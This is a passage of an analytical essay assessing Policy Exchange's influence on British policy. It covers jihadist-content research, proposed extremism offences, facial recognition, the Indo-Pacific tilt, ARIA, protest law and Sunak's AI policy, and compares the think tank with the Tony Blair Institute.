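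In a year, BlackLight collected more than 1.3 million posts from channels that its staff had identified as jihadist, mostly on the messaging service Telegram. Fisher and Prucha concentrated on about 300,000 reposts, reasoning that these were the posts the movement most wanted people to see. The reposts came from more than 8,900 channels, 97 per cent of which belonged to a single connected network, so a follower who lost one channel could find the same material on another. Fisher and Prucha also counted at least 100 new official items in an average week. These findings are decent evidence that deleting channels one at a time would not work.

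The claim that made headlines was that Britain had the "biggest audience" in Europe for jihadist web content, as the BBC reported it. The claim was based on clicks on shortened web links in some of the posts. The companies that provide such links record roughly where each click comes from. Between mid-February and early May 2017, Britain had 6,107 clicks, the most in Europe and the fifth most in the world.

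In *Some Reflections on Locating Online Viewers of Jihadist Content*, Bodo objected that many of the people who clicked may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Jihadist channels regularly told their followers to use one. Bodo also pointed out that the report did not disclose the links, and asked whether the quantity of propaganda mattered as much as its power to persuade, which ISIS's defeats might have weakened.

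Fisher replied in a CPD Blog post, also titled *The New Netwar*. He argued that the channels would not need to keep reminding followers to use VPNs if they were already using them. He added that few people would choose to route their traffic through Turkey, Saudi Arabia or Iraq, which were all near the top of the list. That is a fair defence of the figures for those countries, but not for Britain, where a VPN user might well choose to appear. The figures also count clicks rather than people, and some clicks will have come from journalists, researchers and the police. One link, to a single Telegram channel, drew 21,296 clicks, equal to about two-fifths of the total from the top six countries, so the ranking may depend heavily on who followed that channel.

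Fisher and Prucha also disputed the finding in *Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2017) that Twitter was no longer a place where ISIS supporters could flourish. They replied that Twitter accounted for 40 per cent of clicks with a known source. But the source was known for only 35 per cent of clicks, so those known to come from Twitter were about 14 per cent of the total. A share measured over three months also cannot show whether the traffic had fallen since 2014. The two teams were partly measuring different things. Conway and colleagues accepted that ISIS still distributed propaganda on Twitter, but argued that its community there had broken up. Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019) later agreed with Conway and colleagues, and reported that much of the community had moved to Telegram.

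### Sanctions and a new offence

Policy Exchange also had ICM poll 2,001 adults in July 2017, after several terrorist attacks that spring. Some 65 per cent thought the big internet companies were doing too little against online radicalisation, and 14 per cent thought they were doing enough. About three-quarters supported an independent regulator, and a similar share wanted to make it a crime to possess or persistently view extremist material. Respondents agreed less on what counted as extremism, and those who defined it more broadly were keener on tough measures.

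Frampton and colleagues proposed to put pressure on the companies in six steps. Government would begin by asking for stricter rules against extremism, then make the companies help pay for the police unit that finds terrorist material. A new commission would oversee removals. After that would come an independent regulator within or alongside Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, then large fines, and finally prosecution of repeat offenders. The idea comes from a theory of regulation which holds that persuasion works best when everyone knows that punishment is available. (When ICM made people choose between eight measures, fines came seventh.)

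The eventual aim was software that would remove extremist material the moment someone posted it, modelled on PhotoDNA, which checks uploads against a database of known images of child abuse. Such matching works well for copies of a known beheading video but is little help with a new speech or an ambiguous slogan, where somebody has to decide what counts as extremism. The authors were too quick to call that difficulty "surely surmountable". Macdonald and colleagues recommended that companies share systems for detecting suspicious account behaviour, which avoids some of the problem.

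In the most radical proposal, Frampton and colleagues suggested an offence of "aggravated possession and/or persistent consumption" of material that promotes hatred and violence for a political ideology. English law already punished people who spread terrorist publications or kept information of practical use to a terrorist, such as bomb-making instructions, but it did not punish people merely for owning propaganda. Frampton and colleagues argued that the new offence would let police act against people who were far along the path to violence but had not begun to plan an attack.

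They meant to spare researchers and the curious, and they acknowledged the case of Rizwaan Sabir, a student whom police held for seven days in 2008 over al-Qaeda material he had downloaded for his degree. He later received £20,000 in damages. But their scale of seriousness covers more material than the offence itself. Its lowest category includes material that promotes hatred of women or minorities, even if it does not mention violence, and material that only "implicitly" encourages violence. They usually suggested a warning to get rid of material at that level, but police would still be telling people to delete things they could lawfully read in a library.

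### Free speech and the Online Safety Bill

The Online Safety Bill, which became law in 2023, resembled much of this plan. It made Ofcom the regulator of social media and allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Other think tanks on the right were hostile or nervous. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Online Safety Bill will seriously undermine free speech and privacy* (2022), Matthew Lesh called the bill "an incoherent mess". He objected mainly to its treatment of legal but harmful speech, which he expected companies to remove as a precaution. The Centre for Policy Studies welcomed a narrower version but still feared "chilling" effects, according to *Updated Online Safety Bill still risks ‘chilling’ impact on free expression*.

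Policy Exchange's clearest statement on this kind of law remains the 2017 report, which favours restriction. As a first step, the report asked companies to ban more than the law did, which is close to what Lesh objected to. Yet Policy Exchange often defends free speech elsewhere. A case study in REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, credits Frampton with a later Policy Exchange report, *On Islamophobia* (2019). *On Islamophobia* opposed an official definition of the term, partly because a vague one could inhibit legitimate criticism of religion.

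These positions could be consistent. Someone who believes that the state should suppress calls to violence and otherwise leave opinion alone could support deleting ISIS videos and also resist a loose definition of Islamophobia. Frampton and colleagues do say that Britain has had "good reason" to be reluctant to act against hate speech. But the lowest category of their proposed offence relies on "hatred" and implied meaning, so it has the same vagueness that Frampton later criticised. Most of the conflict would disappear if they had confined the offence to material that openly encourages violence.

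### Facial recognition and other surveillance

The argument over liberty is sharper when the state monitors individuals. Frampton and colleagues suggested wider use of Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, including against people who possess and consume extremist material. These measures let the Home Secretary impose curfews, GPS tags and internet restrictions on terrorism suspects whom prosecutors cannot charge. Halem and Solarz Hendriks proposed a national early warning system that would use AI and data from telecoms networks to spot threats that human analysts miss, but they set no limits on whose data it could use.

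Policy Exchange's policing unit also favours police use of live facial recognition. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. An officer then decides whether to stop anyone it matches. Supporters argue that officers cannot memorise thousands of faces, and that a camera van can find wanted people who would otherwise walk past. Civil liberties groups such as Liberty and Big Brother Watch reply that it amounts to an identity check on everyone in the street, though police suspect almost none of them of a crime. They also worry that mistakes will affect ethnic minorities more, and that people will stay away from protests if they expect cameras there.

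Halem and Solarz Hendriks describe how China uses facial recognition to tighten social control, particularly in Xinjiang. The software in a British police van does much the same thing, so the difference has to come from the rules on its use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found those rules inadequate in a case that Liberty had supported against South Wales Police. It ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not consider the technology disproportionate in itself.

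## What governments took up, and what other centre-right think tanks proposed

A think tank has influenced policy, in the strict sense, if a government did something it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without Policy Exchange, so claims about its influence have to rest on indirect evidence. A report cannot have caused a decision that came before it. If ministers adopt an unusual idea soon after one think tank suggests it, that is better evidence of influence than if they adopt one that many people in Westminster already wanted.

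Access, ministers' praise and press coverage are easier to show than influence, and are often mistaken for it. Policy Exchange has had more than 100 meetings with government since 2012, according to DeSmog's profile, so it has access. A minister who praises a report may already have agreed with it, and headlines show only that journalists found it interesting.

### Routes into government

Ministers write forewords for Policy Exchange's reports and speak at its events. Matt Warman, then minister for digital infrastructure, wrote a foreword in 2020 for *Verified*, a report on digital identity. The think tank sets up commissions of former politicians and officials on larger subjects. When it announced one on the Indo-Pacific, it said the commission would help shape a "national and international consensus" and provide a forum "at the highest non-official level".

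People who move into government probably matter more. Anthony Browne, director from 2007, left the next year to work for Boris Johnson, then mayor of London. His successor, Neil O'Brien, became an adviser to George Osborne in 2012, later entered Parliament, and helped found Onward, another centre-right think tank. John Bew, a historian who ran Policy Exchange's work on Britain's place in the world, became Johnson's foreign affairs adviser in Downing Street in 2019 and stayed on under Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak.

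Sunak had run a research unit at Policy Exchange before he became an MP in 2015. In 2017, as a backbencher, he wrote a report for the think tank on the undersea cables that carry internet traffic, and asked for the next defence review to address the threat to them. That review, published when Sunak was chancellor, promised new equipment to protect the cables.

People also move from government to Policy Exchange. Iain Mansfield had been special adviser to the science minister Jo Johnson before he edited the think tank's essays on a new research agency, and Johnson wrote one of them. Because people move in both directions, it is hard to say where an idea started. A minister may also hire someone from a think tank because they already agree, in which case the appointment reflects the minister's views rather than shaping them.

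### The tilt to the Indo-Pacific

Policy Exchange's largest claim of influence concerns the Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 statement of security, defence, development and foreign policy. The Review announced a "tilt" to the Indo-Pacific, meaning more British trade, diplomacy and military activity in the region from India to Japan. Six days later, Policy Exchange said in *The Integrated Review* (2021) that the government had drawn "to a large extent" on an earlier Policy Exchange report, and that almost the whole Indo-Pacific framework mirrored that report.

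Stephen Harper, a former prime minister of Canada, chaired the commission behind Policy Exchange's report *A Very British Tilt* (2020). The commission's members included a former British defence secretary and a former head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Shinzō Abe, who had just stepped down as prime minister of Japan, wrote the foreword.

The commission wanted Britain to join the CPTPP, a trade pact of Pacific countries, and to become a dialogue partner of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It also wanted more secure medical supplies, a larger military presence and help for the region with cyber security. All of these appear in the UK Government's Review, formally titled *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021). But the commission made about forty recommendations on the region, and a list that long will overlap a good deal with almost any government plan.

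The dates also count against the claim, because the government had the policy, some of the detail and the word "tilt" before Policy Exchange published the report on 22 November 2020. Nearly seven weeks earlier, Dominic Raab, then foreign secretary, had told MPs that no one was talking more than he was about "the Indo-Pacific tilt", according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). At the same hearing he said that Britain was "ambitious to join CPTPP" and described work already under way on supply chains, including those for protective medical equipment.

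The commission's more distinctive proposals had less success. It asked for an Indo-Pacific committee of the National Security Council under the prime minister, a separate published strategy for the region, and a seat in the Quad, the security grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, and it suggested a special envoy. The Review's framework for the tilt includes none of these. Wired-Gov's *Foreign Affairs Committee Reviews Government’s Tilt to the Indo-Pacific* (2023) reported that MPs were still criticising the government for having no written strategy.

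One small detail hints that the Review borrowed from Policy Exchange. The Review states that at least 1.7 million British citizens live in the region. Policy Exchange had reached the same rounded figure by adding up estimates for 13 places, from sources as varied as the Hong Kong census and an online school's advice for families moving to Singapore. It counted Hong Kong twice, once by itself and once within China. If officials took the number from Policy Exchange, they had at least read the report closely, but the Foreign Office may equally have had its own estimate.

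There are other possible explanations for the tilt. Chatham House's *China and Brexit Drive the UK's ‘Tilt’ to Indo-Pacific* (2020) names two in its title, and adds that France had published an Indo-Pacific strategy in 2018 and Germany in September 2020. Other British think tanks had also taken up the subject before Policy Exchange. The Henry Jackson Society's *Global Britain in the Indo-Pacific* (2018) appeared two and a half years before the Harper report, and *The Plus Perspectives*, a collection on the Quad and its possible partners, traces calls in London for a return "east of Suez" to at least 2013.

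Bew is stronger evidence of Policy Exchange's influence than the report. He was the Review's lead author and had written a paper on British strategy in Asia for the think tank in 2017. His 2019 paper for it, *Making Global Britain Work*, urged Britain to help shape a new international order instead of just defending the old one, an idea that became one of the Review's main themes. Policy Exchange gave him a platform and a political audience that a university post might not have. But he was an established historian with views of his own, and Johnson was looking for a foreign policy to go with Brexit. The government says in an annex that it received more than 450 submissions and followed the work of think tanks around the world, without naming any.

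Net assessment is a more convincing example. In 2018 Gabriel Elefteriu recommended that the Ministry of Defence create an office for it, modelled on one in the Pentagon. The Review backed the method, and the ministry set up such an office in 2022. The American model was decades old, so somebody else could have suggested copying it, but Policy Exchange says it was the first to raise the idea publicly in Britain, and the proposal was unusual enough for the match to suggest influence. The technology envoy to the United States, which the think tank proposed in February 2020 and the Review promised a year later, is a smaller example of the same kind.

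The Indo-Pacific tilt has since become less of a priority. John Hemmings of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank concerned with British power abroad, reports in *The implications of the UK's SDR for its Indo-Pacific posture* that Labour's Strategic Defence Review put Europe and the North Atlantic first. He describes at least two decades of Britain "flirting" with a role east of Suez. On that view, Policy Exchange joined a long-running argument when its side was winning.

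### ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that is likely to fail but would matter greatly if it worked. It is modelled on ARPA, now called DARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. Policy Exchange wrote in its commentary on the Integrated Review that its work on ARPA, "embodied in our 2019 collection of essays", had "now become" ARIA.

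Policy Exchange's *Visions of ARPA* came out on 28 January 2020, after the government had committed to creating a British ARPA. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had argued for one on his blog in March 2019. That September he met academics in Downing Street to discuss it, according to the research network CLOSER. The Queen's Speech in October included the agency, and the Conservative manifesto then promised £800 million for it.

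The physicist Richard Jones (2020), in *UK ARPA*, introduced his essay as part of a collection written "in response to the commitment of the UK government". Cummings's motto during the election campaign was reportedly "Get Brexit done... then ARPA". Tooze (2021), in *ARIA, Dominic Cummings and science funding*, reports that Cummings told MPs he had taken the Downing Street job on condition that Johnson double the science budget.

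Policy Exchange could still have influenced the agency's design, because it was still undecided in January 2020. The editors, Mansfield and Owen, made ten recommendations. They wanted an agency without laboratories of its own, run by well-paid project managers who could award funding without peer review or bidding rounds. It should work on technology 10 to 15 years from use, and they thought it was being too cautious if more than half its projects fully succeeded. ARIA looks much like this, but so does DARPA, which Cummings had already wanted to copy.

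The recommendations that went beyond the American model are a better test of Policy Exchange's influence. Mansfield and Owen wanted the science minister to choose two to four missions for the agency and review them every five years. The government instead let ARIA choose its own programmes, although a committee of MPs also wanted a narrower focus. The committee called the plan "a brand in search of a product", according to Dunton (2021), in *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*. Policy Exchange took no side on whether the agency should sit inside UKRI, the main public funder of research, because two former science ministers among its authors disagreed.

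In early 2020 Matt Clifford, then an investor with a newsletter, called the collection of essays "excellent" in *How to design a new ARPA* and recommended all of it. Two years later he became ARIA's first chairman. He may have drawn on the essays in that job, but he was already enthusiastic about a new ARPA.

Kealey opposed the agency in *No to ARPA*, a paper for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, and described Policy Exchange as wanting a vast public investment in "pure, undirected science". That is unfair to Mansfield and Owen, who had ruled out theoretical research in favour of usable technology. But by backing the agency, Policy Exchange was siding with a government that wanted to spend more, against others on the right.

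### Protest law

In July 2019 Policy Exchange published *Extremism Rebellion*, by Richard Walton, a former head of counter-terrorism at the Metropolitan Police, and Tom Wilson. It was about Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement that had blocked roads and bridges in central London that April. *Extremism Rebellion* called for urgent reform of the law so that police could put more restrictions on planned protests and deal better with "mass law-breaking tactics", according to an openDemocracy article republished by Resilience. Just over a year later Priti Patel, then home secretary, promised a bill, which became the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. The Public Order Act followed in 2023.

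In an unusual acknowledgement for a prime minister, Rishi Sunak said at Policy Exchange's summer party on 28 June 2023 that the think tank's work "helped us draft" the government's crackdown on protests. DeSmog's *Rishi Sunak Boasts That Oil Funded Think Tank ‘Helped Us Draft’ Crackdown* (2023) repeats the remark from Politico.

The remark is good but limited evidence. Sunak was thanking his hosts at a party, and it is unclear from the quoted words which act he meant. He was chancellor, with no responsibility for policing, when the Home Office prepared the 2022 act, but he was prime minister when the 2023 act passed. openDemocracy took him to be confirming its earlier reporting that the 2022 law "may have originated" in a Policy Exchange briefing. DeSmog's profile goes beyond what Sunak said by stating that the law was based on the 2019 report.

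Ministers had other reasons to act. Human Rights Watch (2026), which strongly opposes the new laws, attributes them partly to successive governments' reactions to disruptive protests by Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Cressida Dick, who led the Metropolitan Police, said in 2020 that she had been raising the need for new powers with government since the April 2019 protests, three months before Walton and Wilson published. The new public nuisance offence, an important part of the 2022 act, comes from a 2015 proposal by the Law Commission, the official law reform body.

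A Conservative government facing blocked motorways would almost certainly have tightened the law without any think tank's help, but Policy Exchange seems to have influenced how it did so by supplying arguments and perhaps some of the law's content. Of these cases, this is the only one in which the prime minister acknowledged the think tank's influence. That influence makes the secrecy about its donors matter more, although nothing connects ExxonMobil's 2017 gift of $30,000 (about £23,700, not the £30,000 sometimes quoted) to the 2019 report.

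### Sunak's policy on AI

Given Sunak's history with Policy Exchange, one might look for its influence in his AI policy. His government's March 2023 white paper left regulation to existing bodies, such as the data protection and competition authorities, which were to apply five broad principles without a new law. From that spring, Sunak became much more interested in extreme risks. He set up a taskforce on the most powerful models, held an international summit at Bletchley Park in November, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

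Sunak explained his thinking that October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reported that he would not "rush to regulate" but that he thought companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He also defended inviting China to the summit, arguing that a serious strategy had to try to involve all the leading AI powers.

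Sunak's speech at Policy Exchange came seven months later, on 13 May 2024, and was mostly about other things. PoliticsHome's *Rishi Sunak Appeals To Voters To Trust Tories With UK Security* (2024) treated it as an election pitch, which was reasonable, since he called the election nine days later. The official transcript, Sunak's *PM speech on security* (2024), omits several political passages. In what remains, he compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, cites an estimate that it could double productivity in a decade, and mentions experts who rank its risks with pandemics and nuclear war. He also looks forward to using new technology against benefit fraud, which Chris Yiu had proposed at Policy Exchange in 2012, and to live facial recognition, which the think tank's policing unit supports. He doesn't credit Policy Exchange with either idea. Both had many other supporters by then, and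 the speech set out what the government was already doing.

Policy Exchange's two most substantial discussions of AI came too late to affect Sunak. Halem and Solarz Hendriks published theirs after the Conservatives had lost office in July 2024, and de Minckwitz published his in June 2025. Their priorities also differ from Sunak's. Halem and Solarz Hendriks treat China as a rival, whereas Sunak wanted it included in international talks, and de Minckwitz says little about the extreme risks that prompted the Bletchley summit. Policy Exchange's staff may have influenced Sunak in private, since Bew was in Downing Street throughout, but there is little public evidence that his AI policy would have been different without the think tank.

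The AI companies are a more likely source. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within a week they and hundreds of researchers had signed a statement saying that AI posed a risk of extinction. Sunak announced the summit eight days later.

### Blair, Hague and the free-market right

Among think tanks, the Tony Blair Institute came closest to what Sunak did. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague published a report on AI that proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. It would research and test safe AI, and eventually support both a British and an international regulator. They also wanted the government's new taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, far more public computing power, and regulation that moved away from the European Union's approach and closer to the American one.

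The government went on to do much of this. Days after the report, it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. The AI Safety Institute is recognisably a smaller version of Sentinel, without the regulator. In the autumn, ministers announced a large AI supercomputer in Bristol.

By the test applied to Policy Exchange, the evidence that Blair and Hague influenced the government is not conclusive either. When they wrote, the taskforce already existed, Sunak had announced the summit a week earlier, and the March budget had promised about £900 million for computing. The five days between their report and Hogarth's appointment were also too few for the report to have decided how his job would work. Their best claim to influence is Sentinel, because the proposal was specific and came several months before the institute.

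Free-market thinkers took these worries more seriously than their general dislike of regulation might suggest. The Adam Smith Institute published *Tipping Point: On the Edge of Superintelligence* in 2023, two years before Policy Exchange put the word "superintelligence" on a cover. Onward had the best connections, since its former director, Will Tanner, was Sunak's deputy chief of staff. But having a former colleague in Downing Street does not prove that either Onward or Policy Exchange had influence.

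Sunak's wording, like the policies, suggests that his government drew on Blair and Hague's reports, which were titled *A New National Purpose*. In his speech at Policy Exchange, he said that his government had set out to make science and technology "our new national purpose".
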